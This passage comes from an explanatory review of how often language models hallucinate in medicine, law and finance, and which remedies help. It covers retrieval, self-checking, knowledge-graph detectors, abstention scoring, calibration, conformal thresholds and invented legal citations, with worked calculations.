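Vollmer and colleagues also gave DeepSeek the correct section of the guideline, without a search. Its accuracy rose from 4.44 to 4.96, and it didn't hallucinate in any answer. They tested only one model this way, but the result suggests that better searches could prevent some of the remaining errors.

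A study of urology questions, which the scoping review summarises, also found that access to documents can matter more than the size of the model. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and retrieval did better than a newer Llama with 70 billion parameters but no retrieval. The study used only 150 questions, but it gives hospitals with limited budgets a reason to test a small model with good documents before paying for a larger one.

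### Reasoning before the answer

A language model can use what it has already written as input for what it writes next. If it writes out the steps of a problem, often called a chain of thought, it can build on intermediate results instead of producing the answer in one go. Suppose a child weighs 20 kg and needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram, four times a day. A model that reasons in steps writes that each dose is 300 mg and the daily total is 1,200 mg. If it gets the multiplication wrong, a pharmacist can see where the error is.

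However, reasoning can't supply a missing fact. If the model wrongly recalls the dose as 50 mg per kilogram, it can do every calculation correctly and still recommend 4,000 mg a day. Showing those calculations may even make the wrong answer more convincing to someone who doesn't know the right dose.

In the comparison of 11 models on medical tasks, telling models to reason step by step reduced hallucinations, as one would expect if many of them came from faulty reasoning. Basu and Huynh describe Chain-of-Medical-Thought, a method that makes a model follow the steps of a clinical diagnosis when it writes a medical report. The method reduced "catastrophic" hallucinations, in which the model invents or omits a disease, by 38%.

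Extra steps can also introduce errors that the model then passes on. In the tests by Asgari and colleagues, this may be why GPT-4 hallucinated so often when it extracted a list of facts before writing the notes.

The same risk applies when a model checks its own draft. In chain-of-verification, for example, the model tests each of its statements against the available evidence and then revises the answer. Such a check removes some false statements, but it may also replace true statements with false ones. If a share *e* of the statements is false, and the check fixes a share *r* of the false ones and spoils a share *f* of the true ones, it reduces the number of errors only if

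*r* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose a self-check corrects 30% of false statements but makes 5% of true ones false. In a draft with 20 false statements out of 100, it would correct 6 and introduce 4, leaving 18. In a draft with 5 false statements out of 100, it would correct 1.5 on average and introduce 4.75, leaving about 8. With these figures, the check helps only when more than 14% of the statements are false. A self-check that improved a weak model's drafts may therefore, on balance, add errors to a stronger model's.

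Reasoning also takes time. Artsi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it often makes a model produce two to four times as much text, and that an answer can take 5 to 10 seconds. The delay hardly matters for a discharge summary, but it could for a tool that responds to every line a doctor types. They suggest sending routine requests to a faster, simpler model.

The main weakness of a self-check is that the model relies on the same knowledge that produced the error. If it has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it will probably repeat the error when it reviews its answer. Checking the answer against an independent source of facts avoids this problem.

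### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database of established relations, such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". A checking program breaks a model's output into claims of the same form and looks for each one in the graph. If the output says that metformin treats pneumonia, the program finds no such relation and flags the claim, however confident the wording.

Alber and colleagues designed a check of this kind to catch misinformation from their corrupted models. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, reports that the program can screen any model's output almost immediately and runs on consumer hardware. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation.

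That figure is the check's recall, the share of the false passages that it flags. Artsi and colleagues report that its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, was 81.3%. If a set of passages contains 100 false ones, the check will flag about 92 of them and miss about 8. It will raise about 113 alarms, of which about 21 will be false. Both measures are necessary because a check that flagged every passage would have perfect recall without distinguishing false passages from true ones.

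The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 86.3% for these figures. Artsi and colleagues give 85.7%, so their precision, recall or F1 score may be slightly wrong.

Other evidence suggests that curated databases contain information that a language model misses. Artsi and colleagues describe a study that compared GPT-4 with established drug-interaction software on real patients' medication lists. The software found 280 clinically relevant interactions, while GPT-4 found 80. For QT prolongation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm, the software found 85 and GPT-4 found 8. When the researchers asked GPT-4 specifically about that risk, it found 19.

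The accuracy of a check depends on how complete and current its graph is. If the graph lacks a true relation, for example because a drug is new, the program will flag correct statements about it, which lowers precision. If the graph still contains a treatment that doctors have abandoned, the program will approve a recommendation to use it, which lowers recall. A general medical graph also doesn't record whether a particular patient takes metformin.

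### A graph for each patient

*CuraView* addresses this last problem by building a separate graph from each patient's record, which links the patient to diagnoses, drugs, test results and other entries. For every sentence in a hospital summary, the program retrieves the related entries, and a language model classifies the sentence as supported by them, contradicted by them or neither. Each reported contradiction must include the conflicting entry, so a doctor can check it.

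The developers tested the system on 1,103 sentences from the records of 50 patients, after another program inserted errors into some of them. The best version identified 90.9% of the statements that contradicted the record, and 76.5% of the statements it flagged as contradictions did contradict the record.

Error detection depended heavily on how well the software organised the records into graphs. In one case, the first version of the graph represented one patient as three and left the record in seven disconnected pieces. After the developers rewrote the instructions for building the graphs, the F1 score for detecting errors in the same records rose from 0.553 to 0.791.

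It is less clear that a graph works better than ordinary text search. In *CuraView*'s tests, two methods without a graph had F1 scores of only about 0.63 to 0.64. But those methods used Qwen3-Plus, a general model, whereas the best version of *CuraView* used a smaller model fine-tuned for the task. When *CuraView* also used Qwen3-Plus, its F1 score for all types of error was 0.658. Most of its advantage disappears when the model is the same, which suggests that this part of the advantage came from fine-tuning.

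The precision of 76.5% would probably be much lower in a hospital, where errors are rarer than in the test. The program that inserted the errors rewrites 40% of sentences by default. At that rate, 400 of 1,000 test sentences would be false. The detector would catch 364 of them and raise 112 false alarms among the 600 true sentences, a false-alarm rate of 19%. If only 15 of 1,000 sentences were false, as in the consultation notes that Asgari and colleagues examined, the detector would catch about 14 of them and, at the same false-alarm rate, raise about 184 false alarms. Only 7% of its alarms would be correct, and doctors might soon stop reading them.

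Real hallucinations also differ from the inserted ones. When the developers ran *CuraView* on 25 summaries by the medical model Meditron, it flagged 45 of 154 sentences and classed 38 of them as invented facts. This was the type it had identified worst in the main test, with an F1 score of 0.11. No doctor checked the 45 flags, so nobody knows how many were correct.

Two examples show how gaps in the structured record limit the detector. In one, the program that inserted errors had changed "chest pain" to "severe chest pain", and the detector missed it because the record didn't include the pain's severity. In the other, the summary correctly stated that a patient had received fluids through a drip, but the detector flagged this because nobody had entered the treatment as a procedure. A better language model might well have raised the same false alarm, because the record was incomplete.

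### How strong is the evidence?

Basu and Huynh reviewed 44 studies of ways to reduce hallucination in healthcare, published up to April 2025. They rated only 11 as high quality. Where the studies gave figures, retrieval reduced factual errors by 30% to 50%, knowledge graphs reduced hallucinations by 25% to 45%, and self-checking improved factual accuracy by 20% to 35%. The studies used different models, tasks and definitions, so these ranges don't show which method is best, and Basu and Huynh did not combine the results in a meta-analysis.

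Vollmer and colleagues found a reduction of about 90%, which is far outside the range for retrieval. This is most likely because the guideline always contained an answer to their questions, though their models were also newer than those in the review.

Some of the review's figures need caution. It gives 85% to 95% as the reduction in hallucinations from human oversight in one place, and as the accuracy of systems with human oversight in another. These measures differ, since raising a model's accuracy from 80% to 90% would only halve its errors. Basu and Huynh also note that researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures.

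Combining methods has generally worked better than using one alone. In one study, retrieval combined with checks on low-confidence statements reduced hallucinations by 40% to 60%. If, for example, retrieval removes 40% of errors and a check removes 30% of those left, the total reduction is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58%. But the errors left after retrieval may be the hardest to detect, and the check would then remove fewer of them.

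The scoping review searched for work published up to the end of July 2026. Only five of its 21 sources were empirical studies, and the other 16 were reviews, conceptual papers and opinion pieces. Retrieval was the technical remedy the sources discussed most often, which shows that it is popular but not that it works. The two reviews also share several sources, including MMed-RAG and the comparison of 11 models, so they do not independently confirm each other.

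Basu and Huynh found little evidence from routine care, so before buying a retrieval system, a hospital could run its own version of the fixed-model experiment, using its staff's questions and its own documents. The test should include some questions that those documents don't answer, because the guideline benchmark didn't cover that case.

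## Can a model be made to abstain when it does not know?

No document collection contains the answer to every question, and sometimes the safest output is "I don't know". But the tests that developers use to compare models discourage that response.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests of language models and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong.

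Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. Ranking the two models by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a probability *p* of being right can then expect

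*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should abstain. One that is 95% likely to be right would gain half a point.

The model must be told the penalty for a wrong answer, because how confident it should be before answering depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. With that information, a model can guess freely in a quiz and abstain more readily when errors are more harmful.

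They also tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced both errors and right answers in all four models. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and the safeguard withholds 10 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 50% to 40%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy will reject the safeguard. If each right answer earns a point and each error loses one, the score rises from 0 to 20.

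Rewarding a model for abstaining can also teach it to abstain on questions it could answer correctly. Hu and colleagues describe this as one side of a training dilemma, because a model trained only on right answers learns to guess.

### Estimating uncertainty

Following a 90% rule requires an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. The easiest method is to ask the model for a percentage, but that percentage is itself generated text and may differ from the probabilities the model uses to choose its answer. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) recorded both the stated percentage and the model's probabilities on medical questions that had no right answer among the options. Llama 3 8B stated an average confidence of 97% but gave its chosen option an average probability of 28%.

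Newer models can be overconfident too. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol whether texts contained hallucinations. It stated at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, including 69% of the wrong ones. A reviewer who checked only the less confident verdicts would have found fewer than a third of the errors.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Two answers can mean the same thing in different words, so a program first groups them by meaning. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

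*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. If all ten answers to a question name the same drug, *H* is 0. If eight name one drug and the other two name two different ones, *H* is 0.64. If all ten name different drugs, it is 2.3. Software can make the model abstain when *H* exceeds a chosen value.

Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree is better at revealing missing training data than wrong training data. A model that never learned a fact will often give scattered answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did with three different dates for Kalai's birthday. A model that learned a false fact from many documents may repeat it every time, so its answers have an entropy of zero.

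Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. The usual version, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 40 answers with 65% confidence, of which 26 (65%) are right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.12.

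In tests by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, GPT-5 had a calibration error of only 0.04 on ordinary medical questions. Mistral 7B, a small open model, had an error of 0.49 because its stated confidence averaged 99% but half its answers were wrong.

A model can have a low calibration error even when its confidence doesn't help identify its wrong answers. For example, a perfectly calibrated model may attach the same confidence to every answer, and then no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. The hallucination-judging study therefore also measured how often a correct verdict had higher confidence than an incorrect one. For five models designed to return a verdict with a probability, the averages ranged from 0.67 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

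### When the right answer is missing

Tahermazandarani and colleagues took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Choosing that option counted as abstaining, and any other choice was wrong.

| Model | Abstained | Wrong with confidence above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 42.8% |
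| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 82.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 76.0% |

Every model abstained on fewer than 40% of the questions. GPT-5 abstained about half as often as GPT-4o but made far fewer confident errors. Its average stated confidence was 81% on the ordinary questions and 69% on these, so it often chose a wrong option, but with lower stated confidence. A hospital could reject answers with a stated confidence of 80% or less, but it would probably lose many right answers too, because GPT-5's average on ordinary questions was barely above that level.

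The wording of the replacement option may have lowered the abstention rates. Suppose a question asks which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy, and the options are vitamin A, vitamin D, vitamin K and "insufficient information". A student who knows the answer is vitamin C could reasonably object that the question gives enough information but the list omits the answer. "None of the above" would have been a clearer option.

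Another of the study's results is less worrying than its conclusion suggests. The researchers added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete, and criticised the models for staying just as confident. But the questions were otherwise unchanged and the models' accuracy hardly moved, so a well-calibrated model's confidence should hardly have dropped.

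Several studies from autumn 2026 repeat the idea with newer models. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the clearer option, replacing the correct answer with "none of the above" in 2,382 questions about clinical judgment. A separate test kept the correct answer and added an option to abstain. The 23 models tested included Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B. Most of the 23, including the most accurate, had trouble recognising missing answers and using the option to abstain. The study required an immediate choice, so models that can reason first might do better.

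*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports results for eleven models that had to match questions to a shared pool of answers. Some questions were unanswerable because the pool lacked the right answer. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on every benchmark, but it still answered 54% of the unanswerable questions on a medical benchmark, compared with 17% on a reading-comprehension benchmark.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested whether models fail to abstain even when they can solve the problem. They gave models 1,118 mathematics questions, first with the right answer among the options and then without it. The second time, they told the models to abstain if no option was valid and warned that they would deduct a point for a wrong choice. On questions that a model had answered correctly in every run of the first version, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option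 10.2% of the time, Gemini 3.0 Flash 9.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4%. More training data would not obviously prevent these errors, because the models could already solve the problems.

The instructions made a large difference. When Kim and Jung stated the penalty but not that every option might be wrong, Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate rose from 9.1% to 31.2%. Changing the penalty from half a point to two points had almost no effect. This is weak evidence against the proposal to state penalties, because all of these penalties were light. A right answer earned four points, so even with a two-point penalty, a guess was worthwhile if it had more than a one-in-three chance of being right. However, Kim and Jung cite an earlier study in which models often failed to abstain even under high penalties.

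A high abstention rate can be misleading on its own. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a test on Arctic science, ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of questions even when the right answer was available, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2%. Removing the right answer raised the abstention rates of eight models by an average of only 5 percentage points. A hospital should therefore compare a model's abstention rates on answerable and unanswerable questions.

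### Choosing a threshold from labelled cases

A confidence score can be useful even if it is poorly calibrated, provided that someone has compared it with known errors. Conformal risk control uses labelled cases to set a threshold that keeps an average error rate below a chosen limit. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, apply it to medical summaries. Their system, also called CARE, keeps the summary and flags doubtful sentences for a clinician, so it abstains sentence by sentence. It works as follows:

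1. A language model writes summaries of a set of documents. In the main tests, this was Llama 3.3 70B.
2. GPT-5 labels each summary sentence as supported by the source document or not. These labels serve as the truth when CARE sets its threshold.
3. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, rates each sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). The average is the sentence's score.
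4. A program tries different thresholds and flags every sentence whose score is at or below the threshold. A document counts as a failure if it contains at least one hallucinated sentence without a flag.
5. The program picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

(failures + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where *n* is the number of labelled documents and α is the chosen limit. For new documents, CARE needs only the scores from GPT-5-mini and this threshold.

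With 350 labelled documents and a limit of 15%, the threshold may leave at most 51 failures, because (51 + 1)/351 is 14.8% and (52 + 1)/351 is 15.1%. The added 1 counts the next document as a failure in advance. If that document comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any one of the 351, so its average chance of failure can't exceed 15%.

This guarantee holds even if GPT-5-mini's scores are inaccurate, but poor scores make CARE flag more sentences, and in the extreme case all of them. The guarantee also depends on new documents resembling the labelled ones, and Bedi and colleagues found that thresholds transferred less reliably to other kinds of document. It covers only the average, so CARE could stay within the limit and still fail on every document about a rare disease.

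Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on five kinds of document, randomly splitting them into labelled and test documents 100 times. At the 15% limit, the average failure rate ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. CARE flagged 8% to 24% of summary sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the labelled hallucinations. Existing detectors used without this procedure, at their default threshold, exceeded the limit in five of seven tests.

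Many of CARE's flags were false alarms. In the summaries of doctor-patient conversations, 4.4% of sentences contained a labelled hallucination. CARE caught 87.5% of these but flagged 13.7% of all sentences, so only about 28% of its flags were correct (0.875 × 4.4 / 13.7). The same calculation gives 22% to 49% across the five kinds of document.

CARE also looks for important source sentences that the summary left out. It uses two thresholds, one for a sentence's importance and one for how likely the summary is to have omitted it. Choosing the first threshold from labelled cases and then adding the second without such a check raised the share of missed omissions to between 19% and 50%. CARE therefore tests pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, from lenient to strict, and stops at the first pair that it can't show to be safe with 95% confidence. It then uses the passing pair that gives clinicians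 the least to read. With a 15% limit on misses, this needs at least 19 labelled documents. With only 18, a pair with a 15% miss rate would still have a 5.4% chance (0.85^18) of missing nothing, which is above the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

### When the labels miss hallucinations

The guarantee holds only with respect to the labels. Suppose a threshold fails on 20 of 100 labelled documents by leaving one hallucination unflagged in each, but the labels miss half of those hallucinations. The program counts 10 failures and accepts the threshold, which should have been stricter.

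Bedi and colleagues measured this effect by relabeling some hallucinations as "supported", choosing the threshold again, and testing it against the original labels. The table shows the share of documents with an unflagged hallucination, for which the limit was 15%.

| Documents | Original labels | 20% of hallucinations missed | 50% missed | Misses match the scoring model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
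| Doctor–patient conversations | 12.2% | 14.7% | 17.9% | 17.3% |
| Notes on hospital stays | 12.5% | 15.8% | 16.7% | 16.2% |
| Chest X-ray reports | 5.7% | 5.9% | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| Private hospital's records | 12.8% | 15.9% | 23.9% | 27.1% |
| Biomedical articles | 6.8% | 12.4% | 24.1% | 6.6% |

When a fifth of the hallucinations were missing from the labels, the failure rate slightly exceeded the limit for two of the five kinds of document. When half were missing, it exceeded the limit for all five. The opposite mistake, labelling true sentences as hallucinations, can only make the threshold more cautious.

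Misses of this size are realistic. Two clinicians labelled summaries of 15 of the conversations, and GPT-5 had found on average only 48% of the hallucinated sentences each of them identified. CARE left a hallucination unflagged in three of these summaries (20%) according to one clinician and in four (27%) according to the other, though 15 documents are too few for a reliable rate. Across all 46 documents the clinicians labelled, the rates were 11% and 9%, and CARE flagged 88% of the hallucinations they found.

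GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini may also miss the same errors because they belong to the same model family. On the conversations, GPT-5-mini gave the highest possible support score to 7 of 19 hallucinated sentences that GPT-5 had missed, so no useful threshold could flag those 7. A hospital can avoid part of this problem by having clinicians label the documents, but clinicians take longer and don't always agree.

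If labellers miss a known share of hallucinations at random, a stricter limit can compensate. When labellers missed half, setting the limit at 7.5% brought the failure rate back below 15% for all five kinds of document. Bedi and colleagues don't recommend relying on this correction, because a hospital rarely knows how many hallucinations its labellers missed, and the misses are unlikely to be random.

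### The price of abstaining

Abstention can withhold good answers as well as bad ones. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested two safeguards on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. One was an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The other was a gate, a program that blocks an answer if

1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3 > 0.55

where *A* is the agreement among three answers, *P* is the overlap between the original answer and the answer to a rephrased question, and *C* is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. Each of the three ranges from 0 to 1.

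The supplied text answered ten of the test's 50 questions, and the models were supposed to abstain on the other 40. They hallucinated on 30% to 50% of all 50 questions without safeguards, and on 0% to 4% with both safeguards. But with both safeguards, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each withheld an answer to one of the ten answerable questions. Ten questions are very weak evidence of how often a model would withhold answers it could have given, and all three models tested are old.

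Most of the reduction in hallucinations came from the instruction, which eliminated them in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini without the gate. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate reduced hallucinations from three questions to two. On its own, the gate let GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answer seven of the ten questions for which two sources contradicted each other. The models picked one source and repeated its answer consistently. The lowest values Hintsanen reports for these answers are 0.67 for *A*, 0.46 for *P* and 0.26 for *C*, which give a gate score of 0.54, just below the threshold.

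The gate looked much better in a second test, where it blocked 98% to 100% of the answers to 100 questions that came with no text. But the test counted every answer without a supporting text as a hallucination, even if it was true, so a gate this strict would also block nearly all correct answers from memory.

These methods also require more computation. Hintsanen's gate needs at least four answers for every one it shows the user. CARE needs five ratings for each summary sentence and more for each sentence in the source. Bedi and colleagues estimate a cost of $0.87 per document for the longest records, which is small compared with the cost of a clinician's time.

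Staff time is harder to find. When Bedi and colleagues used a similar procedure to reject whole summaries instead of flagging sentences, it rejected 28% to 84% of them, including many without a hallucination. Flagging sentences avoids that waste, but checking for omissions can still require a lot of reading. For the private hospital's records, CARE flagged an average of 236 source sentences per document for clinicians to check, or 66% of the source.

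In a small trial, three clinicians completed 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE's help. With CARE, the share of important omissions that either the clinician or CARE pointed out rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. But the clinicians corrected flagged hallucinations about as often as unflagged ones. Clinicians miss many errors without help, and this trial gives no evidence that flags solve that problem.

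A developer can reduce the burden on staff by sending uncertain cases to another model first. In the study of hallucination judges, passing a model's least confident verdicts to other models improved balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on texts with hallucinations and accuracy on texts without them) by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points for three of five types of hallucination. It brought little or no gain for the other two, logical contradictions and failures to follow instructions. It also would not help much with mistakes that models share, like those in the orthodontics audit.

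A scoring rule can account for staff time by deducting points when the model passes a case to a person. If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses *L* points, and a referral loses *c* points, the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds (*L* − *c*)/(1 + *L*). With a nine-point penalty for errors and no deduction for referrals, the threshold is 90%. It falls to 85% if each referral loses half a point, and to 70% if each loses two. A clinic with few specialists may therefore reasonably accept answers in cases that a large hospital would refer to a person, although its patients would be exposed to more errors.

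## Do the same causes and remedies hold in law and finance?

Most of the evidence on remedies so far comes from medicine, where the truth about a patient can be hard to establish. In law, invented court cases keep reaching judges even though they should be among the easiest hallucinations to catch, since anyone can find out within minutes whether a case exists.

### Invented cases in court

The ChatGPT brief of 2023 came from *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the decisions, the claimant's lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated.

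Lawyers caught citing invented cases sometimes do it again. *Beyond the Mirage*, published by the New York State Bar Association, describes an appeal by a borrower who had lost a mortgage foreclosure case. The lender's lawyer noticed that the opening brief from the borrower's lawyer cited six nonexistent cases. The borrower's side blamed citation or formatting errors and cited more invented cases in the same response. Its reply brief admitted "a serious error" but contained more fabrications. In total, the appeal papers contained 23 fake citations, and the court upheld every order the borrower had challenged.

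Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a public database of such cases. It held 2,334 in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). With few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so the count leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed.

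The number of new cases seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, but part of the fall may be due to a delay in recording. By Robert's figures, 944 cases date from before 2026, but the database contained only about 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin has evidently added more than 200 older cases since then, so the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

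Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites evidence against crediting better models. Over eight generations of ChatGPT models, the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 had a higher rate than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1, and tools that search for cases may have helped more than improvements in what models can produce without searching.

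The medical findings on sparse data may explain why models invent cases more often than laws. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent that models cited in their answers. The models hallucinated 66.9% of the precedents but only 14.8% of the laws. A country's main statutes appear in many documents, whereas few people write about most court decisions. The researchers did not count how often each source appeared in the training data, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Providing the text of the relevant laws lowered the hallucination rate for every model tested.

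Some people don't look the cases up because they lack a paid legal database, though Hicks points out that Free Law Project, the nonprofit she writes for, offers a free citation search. Others wrongly believe that the software has already checked. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who thought her AI tool was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and verified citations. It didn't verify them, and nonexistent cases appeared in eight court filings.

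A person may use AI output without having set out to use AI. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response to an internet search.

### Real cases that don't support the claim

A citation search shows that a case exists but not that it says what a lawyer claims. In February 2026, a US federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). In a Delaware case, a lawyer removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotes but left the false legal claims in the brief (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*).

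Retrieval does little to prevent this kind of error. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" on the basis that its tool linked only to documents in its own database, so every link led to a real document. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) note in *Hallucination-Free?* that a tool could meet this standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question. They instead counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

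The Stanford-led team wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test so that they could not choose questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers put the questions to three commercial tools in spring 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, missed the point or gave no sources for its main claims. The table's last column is calculated from the others and excludes incomplete answers.

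| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 18% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had almost the same overall hallucination rate, but nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers were misleading. Both tools and Westlaw's hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without any documents. Westlaw's rate may be high partly because its answers were long, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and one false claim was enough for an answer to count as a hallucination.

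The causes also varied. Among Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, 47% involved a search that missed the most relevant sources, and 38% involved a source that did not apply, such as one from the wrong jurisdiction. Among Westlaw's, 61% involved a reasoning error, often with suitable documents at hand. Better documents would not prevent such errors. In one answer, Westlaw attributed the defendant's statement to the court. In another, it claimed that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which is impossible.

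These rates are now mainly of historical interest, because LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test. They also never reflected everyday use, since Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions to test the companies' claims.

Newer studies test whether models can do the checking. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, used New York court decisions to build 3,396 claims, each of which the cited decision supported, contradicted or did not address. The best models labelled up to 97% correctly, but they still accepted some unsupported claims even when they had the full text of the decision. Models found missing support harder to detect than contradiction, which fits the results for *CuraView*, the medical detector that was worst at identifying invented facts.

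Results were much weaker on material closer to actual filings. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) took 1,300 excerpts from briefs and inserted the kinds of errors they had found in court documents. GPT-5, working as an agent, had a recall of 84.4% but an F1 score of only 55.0%. Those figures imply a precision of about 41%, so roughly six in ten of its alarms were false. It also needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. A lawyer could use such a checker to decide which citations to read first, but would still have to read them.

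Even a correctly described case may no longer be good law. In a preliminary test by Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law by citing a real decision that no court had overturned. But that decision described the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A citator, a commercial service that tracks which cases courts have overturned, would have found nothing wrong if it checked only the cited decision.

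### Invented figures in financial summaries

In finance, the clearest evidence concerns fine-tuning. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) tested whether training on financial text makes a model's summaries more reliable. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on 1,000 artificial examples of financial writing, such as summaries and lists of risks. They trained a second version on those examples plus 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculations.

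Each model summarised 240 short texts, of which 80 came from companies' annual reports and the rest were artificial. Half of the texts contained no absolute amounts, so any such amount in their summaries had to be invented. Li and Liu sorted the hallucinations into three levels by how hard they are to detect:

1. Overt: an invented amount with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion". A program can find these by searching for currency symbols and codes.
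2. Covert and explicit: an invented amount without a currency, such as "3.3 billion". A program has to extract the numbers and look for each one in the source.
3. Covert and implicit: an unsupported claim about a quantity that gives no figure, such as "maintained stable debt levels". Finding these requires some understanding of the text.

The table shows the share of summaries in which a program counted at least one hallucination at each level. The same amount can count at both of the first two levels.

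| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Overt | Covert, explicit | Covert, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Financial writing | 1,000 | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Financial writing | 3,500 | 64.6% | 16.2% | 9.6% |
| Writing, concepts and calculations | 3,500 | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

The paper's abstract gives 98% for overt hallucinations in the last row, but the detailed count of 218 out of 240 summaries supports 90.8%.

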